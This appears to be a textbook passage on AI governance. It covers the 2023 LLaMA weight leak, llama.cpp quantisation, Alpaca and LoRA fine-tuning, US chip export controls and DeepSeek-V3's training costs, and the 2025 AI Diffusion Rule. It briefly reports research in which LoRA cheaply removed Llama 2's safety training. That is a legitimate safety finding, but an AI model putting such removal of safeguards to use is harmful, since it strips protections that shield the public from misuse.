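Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. Meta granted access case by case, mainly to academics and researchers in government, civil society and industry, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Only approved researchers could run or modify the models on their own machines.

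On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent link on the forum 4chan, and it spread quickly, according to CyberScoop. Torrents let people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so Meta had no single website to shut down. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta didn't deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended the release strategy.

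Meta's lawyers and contractors tried to have the copies they could find taken down. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in that project's network of copies. Hugging Face also received a takedown request, which osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)*, a public post on the affected page. These notices made the weights a little harder to find but had no effect on the torrent. It also isn't clear that copyright protects weights, since a computer sets their values during training.

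### Running LLaMA on a laptop

Most people who downloaded the larger models didn't own a machine that could run them at full precision. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released an inference program called llama.cpp, whose goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4 bits per weight. "This was hacked in an evening," says the first description of *llama.cpp* (2023). The program divides the weights into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each group. It then rounds every weight in the group to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits. The memory formula from the first section shows how much this saves:

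| Version | Exact parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB |

The real files are somewhat larger because of the scaling factors. At 16 bits, the 65B model needs two A100s, the 80 GB data-centre chips that Meta trained it on. At 4 bits, it fits on an expensive laptop with 64 GB of memory, and the 7B model fits on an ordinary laptop.

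Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes running the 7B model on his laptop on the day llama.cpp came out and the 13B model the next morning. On 12 March someone got the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about 10 seconds per token. A day later someone else ran it on a Pixel phone at 26 seconds per token. Laptops were fast enough to be useful, but these two devices were too slow to be practical, since a 1,000-token answer would have taken nearly three hours even on the Raspberry Pi. Willison was delighted, but he also listed spam, romance scams and disinformation among the likely uses, and noted that OpenAI had limited control over how people used its own models but none over a model running on someone's own computer.

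### Alpaca

LLaMA had learned to continue text, and the smaller versions were not much good at following instructions. On 13 March a Stanford group released a fix. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and asked an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce more in the same style. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the examples for three hours on eight A100s, which cost less than $100. (This is a form of distillation, which a later section covers.)

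Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised the group, but it is weaker evidence of equal quality than it seems, because the judges had built Alpaca, the test used only single questions and answers, and Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. The experiment still showed that people could turn LLaMA into a passable assistant with very little additional computing. The fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours, about 1/3,400 of the 82,432 Meta used to train the original 7B model.

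Alpaca didn't depend on the leak, because academics were among the people Meta had intended to have LLaMA. The group asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights, and it barred commercial use, as both LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms required. But it published the examples and the training recipe, so anyone with the leaked weights could make their own Alpaca. The group soon took down its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but by then other people could run the same kind of model with no filter.

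### How low-rank fine-tuning works

Eight A100s are still more than most hobbyists have. The Stanford group adjusted every weight in the model, which takes far more memory than running it because the computer also has to store the latest correction to each weight and, with the usual training method, two running averages of past corrections. Training this way commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 107 GB for LLaMA 7B.

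Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had developed it at Microsoft two years before the leak. Much of a language model consists of matrices, grids of weights that multiply the numbers passing through a layer. LoRA changes the effect of a matrix without altering the weights in it:

1. Freeze the original matrix, W₀, which has d rows and k columns.
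2. Add a matrix B with d rows and r columns, and a matrix A with r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is a small number such as 8. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of the same shape as W₀.
3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
4. Train on the new examples, adjusting only A and B. For an input x, the layer now produces **h = W₀x + BAx**, with BA multiplied by a fixed scaling constant.
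5. When training ends, either add BA to W₀, which gives an ordinary model that runs at its original speed, or keep A and B as a small separate file.

The original matrix holds d × k numbers, and the two new ones hold r × (d + k). A typical matrix in LLaMA 7B is 4,096 by 4,096 and holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the two added matrices hold 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Someone who adds such a pair to two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers trains 4.2 million numbers, about 0.06% of the model's total, and can save them in an 8 MB file. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the computer then needs to keep corrections and running averages only for the added numbers.

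Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning changes a model in relatively few independent ways, so a low-rank matrix can capture most of the change. Their experiments supported this. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models, including GPT-3, where it cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. LoRA saves mainly memory, and training took only about a quarter less time, because the computer still has to run each example through all the frozen weights and pass the error back through them. A low rank works best when the model already has most of the ability the new task needs. Harder tasks may need more trained numbers, which makes LoRA more like ordinary fine-tuning.

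Within days of Alpaca's release, a programmer reproduced it with LoRA in a few hours on a single gaming graphics card. In May 2023 researchers at the University of Washington combined LoRA with 4-bit weights, a method they called QLoRA, and fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on one 48 GB chip. Later that year Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove most of the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200.

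### What people still couldn't build

The torrent let people run and modify LLaMA, but it did not include the training data or training code. Touvron and colleagues had listed their data sources, all of them public, and the share of each in their paper. Two-thirds of the data was filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive. Other groups could use the paper to rebuild a similar dataset without the leaked files.

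The leak didn't give anyone Meta's computers either. The final run for the 65B model used 2,048 A100s for 21 days. The runs for all four sizes took about 1.8 million chip-hours, but Meta's researchers estimated that they had used the 2,048 chips for a total of about five months, which is roughly 7.5 million chip-hours, or $15 million at $2 per chip-hour. The remaining chip-hours presumably went to experiments and failed attempts, and someone who downloaded the weights could not work out from them what Meta had learned along the way.

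Organisations that had the chips caught up quickly. In May 2023 MosaicML, an American startup, published MPT-7B, a model about as good as LLaMA 7B that it had trained from scratch for around $200,000. Later that month a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon 40B, which was in roughly the same class as the largest LLaMA. If Meta had kept its weights secure, the public would probably have waited about two months longer for comparable small models and about three months longer for larger ones. LLaMA cost more to train than GPT-2, so fewer organisations could produce an equivalent, but this did not give Meta a longer lead than OpenAI had with GPT-2.

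### Meta's release policy since the leak

Meta stopped vetting researchers and, in July 2023, let the public download the next version under its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), which also permitted most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Llama became a common starting point for models built by others, including governments. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts 36 disclosed instances of government-backed projects outside the United States and China building on an existing model, 14 of which used Llama.

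Meta became more cautious in 2026. It withheld the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. The model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed Meta's high-risk threshold before the company added safeguards. In August Meta published a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

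On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks it as the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but behind the best Chinese ones. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

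*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the open model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. The safety training is the weaker of the two assurances, because Lermen's group cheaply removed Llama 2's. Muse Spark Open is much harder to handle than Llama 2, since its weights take up 408 GB even at 4 bits. But six H100s can hold them, and renting six costs $12 an hour at $2 per chip-hour.

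## US chip controls and DeepSeek: restricted hardware, public methods

A company in London can rent by the hour the six H100s that Muse Spark Open needs, but since October 2022 shipping even one H100 to China has required an American licence. The controls target hardware because Chinese engineers can read the same papers as everyone else. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones on many tests, and reported a training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek had trained the model on chips designed to comply with the first version of the rules, which had a large gap, so the model did not prove that the controls had failed, though many people thought it did.

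### How the rules measure a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most American export controls on technology. Its rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and BIS would normally refuse applications. The rule also restricted exports of the machines used to make such chips, so that Chinese factories couldn't easily make their own.

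A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits, one on arithmetic and the other on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. BIS now calls the measure of arithmetic total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = trillion operations per second × bits in each operation**

An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. It does about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP comes out the same either way. The limits were 4,800 for TPP and 600 GB a second for data exchange.

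The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one. The H800, which it designed for Chinese customers, does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. This slows training because thousands of chips must repeatedly combine their results, though good programming can avoid much of the delay.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also set lower TPP limits for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density rule, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP 32 points below one of the new limits.

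| Chip | TPP | Data exchange with other chips | Memory speed | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Licence since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

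The H20 can do 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which makes it a poor chip for training, but it reads its memory faster. A chip producing text for a few users spends nearly all its time reading the model's weights from memory, so the H20 is good at running models. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to license them again that July.

In January 2026 BIS went further and began considering licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB a second. These include the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States, and can ship to China at most half the volume of a product that they sell to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. At that point, according to Tom's Hardware, Beijing hadn't approved H200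 imports for large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance because it wanted them to use Chinese chips where possible.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers have bought restricted chips through companies in third countries and relabelled them or lied about where they were going. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. A newer estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis is much larger. The firm says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, that is enough power for about 1.2 million of them. Both figures are inferences about a hidden trade, and the width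 of Grunewald and Fist's range suggests how little anyone knows about its size.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting time on machines abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian data centre could therefore legally buy H100s and rent them to a customer in Beijing, and so could a data centre in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the resulting capacity for five to seven years. It also found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

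Moving training data to chips abroad posed little difficulty. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held the training data for a model they planned to build on rented Nvidia chips.

Washington was slow to respond. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) reported in June that cloud providers still had no binding duty to check who their customers were. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the act would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology when it could pose a serious security risk. The release of Kimi K3 in July drew more attention to the problem, and by August a government agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc,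 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, BIS (2026) released an interim final rule to stop companies getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Interim final rules take effect before the public has commented on them, and this one came into force three days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

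According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule controls the supply of chips to data centres. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through its Singapore subsidiary. Sites networked to work as one count together towards the threshold. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

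Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s, which is a small data centre but still a lot of computing. A customer could in principle rent that much from each of several unconnected sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use are exempt.

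A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Singapore had been in the news because of Megaspeed, a local data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, whose country caps on chips never took effect.

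The early effects were commercial. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by 4 December, and reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. SemiAnalysis expected Chinese laboratories to move training home and keep running models abroad. That would make sense, because it is much easier to spread users across many small sites than to spread a training run.

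The rule applies to suppliers with "knowledge" of how a data centre will use its chips, which in export law includes deliberate ignorance. How well it works will depend on whether suppliers can identify the users behind front companies and resellers and find out what they are doing with the chips.

### Checking DeepSeek's arithmetic

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail for an outsider to check the training run. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 gives the computation:

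**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours in total, including 2.664 million for this main stage. Dividing the computation by the main stage's hours gives about 343 trillion FLOP a second for each chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. That is believable for a well-run job, though a little below the 50% that the European Commission assumes. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so it used only about 17% of the chips' theoretical capacity. The reported hours would not have been enough to train a dense model of the same size on the same data, because using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have required each chip to run at more than three times its 8-bit peak.

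The main stage took 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. It would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s running at the same fraction of their peak. The October 2023 rule would therefore have made this run much harder if DeepSeek hadn't already had its H800s. The remote access rule is less of a barrier to a run of this size, since 758 rented H100s could finish the main stage in under five months at the speed DeepSeek achieved.

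Much of the engineering in the report deals with the H800's slow connections. In each layer of V3, a small program sends every token to 8 of 256 groups of weights, called "experts", which are spread over many chips, and this creates a lot of traffic between them. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It also had chips calculate with one batch of data while another was in transit, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. A laboratory with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to do this.

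V3 matched or beat the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, on most tests with less than a tenth of the roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta had used. The comparison favors DeepSeek because Meta had chosen a dense design. In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly gains in efficiency. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls at the time, but the figures fit his account better than the idea that DeepSeek had found a way to do without large amounts of compute.

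### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek got its figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It disclosed this in its report and said that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Newspapers often compared the figure with American companies' entire budgets.

The cost of those experiments isn't public. Meta's work on LLaMA took about four times as many chip-hours as the final training runs, and at the same ratio, DeepSeek's computing for V3 would have cost around $23 million. That figure is a guess from a single case, and it leaves out salaries and data.

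DeepSeek also didn't rent its chips by the hour. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. The 2,048 H800s alone would have cost about $60 million, if we guess a price of roughly $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed those numbers.

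Repeating DeepSeek's work in 2025 would have cost a newcomer less than it cost DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's report describes the method in detail and the company later published some of its code. The newcomer would still have needed about two thousand good chips for two months and people who knew how to use them.

### Access and performance effects

V3 fits a general pattern in which the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) worked out what that means for large and small developers. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on computing. It rises when chips get cheaper and when better methods need less calculation.

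Rising efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*). It also lets every developer, including those already ahead, achieve higher performance on the same budget (the *performance effect*).

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell much faster than this average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Suppose the computing for some task, capability X, costs $169 million at the start, and that this cost falls 13-fold a year. Three organisations have fixed yearly budgets of $169 million, $13 million and $1 million. The table shows how many times each could pay for X.

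| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of capability X | $169 million | $13 million | $1 million |
| Large budget ($169 million) | 1 | 13 | 169 |
| Medium budget ($13 million) | 1/13 | 1 | 13 |
| Small budget ($1 million) | 1/169 | 1/13 | 1 |

Within two years everyone has X, which is the access effect. By then the largest organisation has 169 times the computing power X requires, so it has probably moved on to something the others can't do. It has 169 times as much computing power as the smallest organisation throughout.

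Epoch AI's figure is the price of using a finished model to reach a given score, not the cost of training one. Part of the fall comes from companies training small models to do what only large ones did before. Training costs have fallen more slowly. An earlier Epoch AI study found that better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, and chips give roughly 30% more calculation per dollar each year. Together these cut training costs nearly fourfold a year. At that rate, each step in the table would take about two years instead of one.

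Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that large investors will usually find dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before everyone else can reach them. They want large developers to test for such capabilities and share their findings, and governments to use the time to build defences or, for the worst cases, to slow the spread. On this view, a chip control gives governments more time, but they gain very little from it if they don't use it to prepare.

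### The case that small developers catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' advantage will shrink anyway, because adding computation brings diminishing returns. Their "meek models" are those with small computing budgets. As a developer adds computation, a model's error in predicting the next token falls towards a floor that training cannot get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Halving the distance to that floor takes about 100 times as much computation, according to a formula that Google DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022.

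Suppose a large developer always has 100 times as much compute as a small one. If the small developer's model is 0.20 above the floor and the large developer's is 0.10 above it, the gap is 0.10. If efficiency then improves 100-fold for both, the models are 0.10 and 0.05 above the floor. The gap has halved, although the large developer still has 100 times the compute. Even if that advantage grew without limit, the large developer's model couldn't go below the floor, so the gap could never exceed the small developer's distance from the floor, which shrinks as efficiency improves.

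The mathematics is sound, but it concerns how well a model predicts a fixed kind of text, not how well it does the tasks people want it to do. A small difference in reliability can matter greatly in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance. Gundlach and his co-authors give evidence from benchmarks that differences in prediction error track differences in ability. Since then, developers have gained a lot from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and from letting models reason for longer. Neither method has a known limit comparable to the floor on prediction error.

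The argument is more convincing for abilities where further improvement stops being useful beyond a certain level. Once a model can translate a business letter well, a better one adds little. But even a small lead may be worth having in a contest such as attacking and defending computer networks. Neither paper should reassure someone who fears that a terrorist will get help with a virus, since both predict that any fixed level of ability will eventually become cheap.

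### Did the controls slow China down?

The evidence on how the chip controls affected Chinese AI is indirect, because nobody can observe what China would have built with free access to American chips. The people best placed to know have mostly said that chips were a serious constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, a later model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation. A developer that has fallen behind has an obvious motive to blame its chips, but these statements also hurt the companies by telling customers that a rival has the better product.

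In a 2025 study of large AI clusters, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power they could identify was in the United States and 15% was in China. The data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners may hide theirs. Chinese factories were not close to filling the gap. In June 2025 the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese output has presumably grown since then.

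A rough formula turns a shortage of compute into a delay:

**delay in years = log(compute disadvantage) ÷ log(yearly gain in training efficiency)**

If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3.7-fold a year, a developer with one-fifth of the compute would reach that level about 15 months later. Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by less than that. One reason is that the best laboratory can get more than its share of the chips, so a national average is a poor guide to its compute. Another is that followers don't have to repeat the leaders' failed experiments. American companies also accuse some Chinese developers of training on answers from American models.

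The controls seem to have had more effect on how many people Chinese companies could serve. DeepSeek disclosed that on one day in February 2025 it used an average of about 1,800 H800s, nearly as many as it had needed to train V3, to process 776 billion tokens for its users. At that rate, processing the roughly 46 trillion tokens a day that Google handles for outside programs would take more than 100,000 H800s. Finding that many chips is much harder than assembling 2,000 from old stock or a discreet supplier. In February 2025 DeepSeek temporarily stopped selling customers more credit because it was short of servers. That November Tencent, the owner of WeChat, said it would spend less on equipment than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing, while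 OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

That last complaint suggests how a shortage of chips for serving users can also slow development, by leaving fewer of them for experiments.

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient, and DeepSeek's work on the H800's connections is good evidence for this. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too, on many more chips. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's terms, a published improvement has its largest performance effect for whoever has the most compute, but it also has an access effect for developers everywhere. A control meant to hold back one country may therefore have slightly helped small developers in all the others, which matters if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability rare.

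A better objection is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software when they could buy them freely. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, run into repeated technical failures, and gone back to Nvidia for training while keeping Huawei's chips for running the model. Huawei's chips were therefore not good enough for the hardest work in 2025. But each year of restrictions gives Huawei more money and practice, and Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 suggests that it is willing to accept slower progress for a few years to avoid depending on American suppliers.

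The controls probably delayed the best Chinese models by months rather than years, and limited Chinese companies' services and experiments considerably more. If so, the decision to license H200s weakens the controls where they have worked best. An H200 has more memory than an H100 and reads it 43% faster, so one server with eight H200s can hold all of DeepSeek-V3's weights at 8 bits and leave over 400 GB for users' conversations. The remote access rule would require a Malaysian data centre to apply for a licence before renting more than 758 H200s to a Chinese company, even while that company might have a licence to buy the same chips for its own building in Shanghai.

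## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: one law for chips and weights

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not cover weights. An American company needed a licence to send a single H100 to Shanghai, but usually not to send an unpublished model, even one that had taken thousands of H100s to train. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions for buyers that the US government trusted. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply.

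### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted the world into 18 allies, the countries under an American arms embargo (plus Macau), and everyone else.

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Generally no licence once the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules | No licence for companies based there, if they store the weights securely |
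| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore | National caps, with separate authorisations for data centres | Licence normally refused to local companies |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

For each country in the middle group, BIS planned to approve licences for up to 790 million TPP of chips (about 50,000 H100s) between 2025 and 2027, and to refuse licences beyond that limit. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice as much. Each buyer could also receive 26.9 million TPP a year (1,700 H100s) without a licence.

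Companies that wanted more could apply for one of two data-centre authorisations. The universal authorisation let companies based in the United States or an allied country build almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in India.

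The national kind covered one company in one country and was open to companies from the middle group. It allowed about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size BIS expected the most advanced training runs to need.

### Exporting and publishing

Under American law, an export is any shipment or transmission of a controlled item out of the country, including uploading a controlled file to a server in Ireland. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. BIS classed weights as technology, so a company could have exported a model by giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco access to its weights. Because AI companies employ many foreign engineers, BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies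 based in the United States or an allied country.

A person in India who uses a model on a server in Virginia receives answers but no weights. BIS said the rule placed no new restrictions on this kind of hosted access, but the question of whether hosted use can count as an export came up again in 2026.

Export law does not apply to most technology and software that someone has already published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. This exclusion is much older than the Diffusion Rule and also covers things like journal articles and library books. Strangely, an American developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a very advanced model to a customer in Delhi, but not to post them online, where anyone in Delhi or Beijing could download them.

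### Category 4E091

BIS added the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, including any fine-tuning, to the American export control list under a new code, 4E091. This threshold is about 30 times the computation DeepSeek used for V3. Reaching it takes 56 million chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak, which would cost $112 million at $2 per chip-hour.

BIS accepted that training compute was only a proxy for what a model can do, and offered to consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because the weights of models below this threshold were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities considerably easier. Biden had used the same number in a 2023 order on reporting large training runs, and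 China has since used it in its draft export controls.

Without a technical note in the rule, a company could have avoided the threshold by passing much of a controlled model's ability to a small model and exporting that instead. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a fifth of that training uses unpublished text written by a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Under the note, the developer would have had to add the closed model's training compute to the small model's total, which would have put the small model over the threshold too.

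BIS also claimed authority over weights made abroad if the developer had trained them on chips covered by American export controls. A French company that trained a large enough model in Paris on H100s would have needed an American licence to sell the weights to a Brazilian company.

### How one open release could lift the line

The first exclusion from 4E091 was for published weights. Developers could also freely export a private fine-tuned version of a published model, unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.) This allowance was generous, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is more than seven times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

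Another exclusion covered closed models less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out, this allowed the threshold to rise as open models improved. To apply it, officials would have gone through these steps:

1. Find the most capable published model, according to a combination of widely used benchmarks.
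2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt every closed model trained with less computation than that.

Suppose two American companies have closed models, one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other with 5 × 10²⁶. Exporting either one requires a licence. Then a developer publishes an open model, and officials decide that matching it would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The smaller closed model can now be exported without a licence. The third column of the table shows what happens if the open model is just as good but its developer has also published a method that needs less compute, so that matching it takes only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

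| Closed model | If matching the open model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | If matching it takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Free to export | Licence |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence | Licence |

The open developer's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American companies' weights from control by publishing a large enough model. BIS's reasoning was based on how capable the open model was, but the legal test was based on how much computation it took to match that model. If an open model reached the same ability with less computation, closed weights could therefore have stayed under control even though people could download that ability. A closed model might no longer have been worth stealing but would still have needed a licence. BIS did specify that once officials had set the threshold, better methods would not lower it.

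### Why BIS left open weights alone

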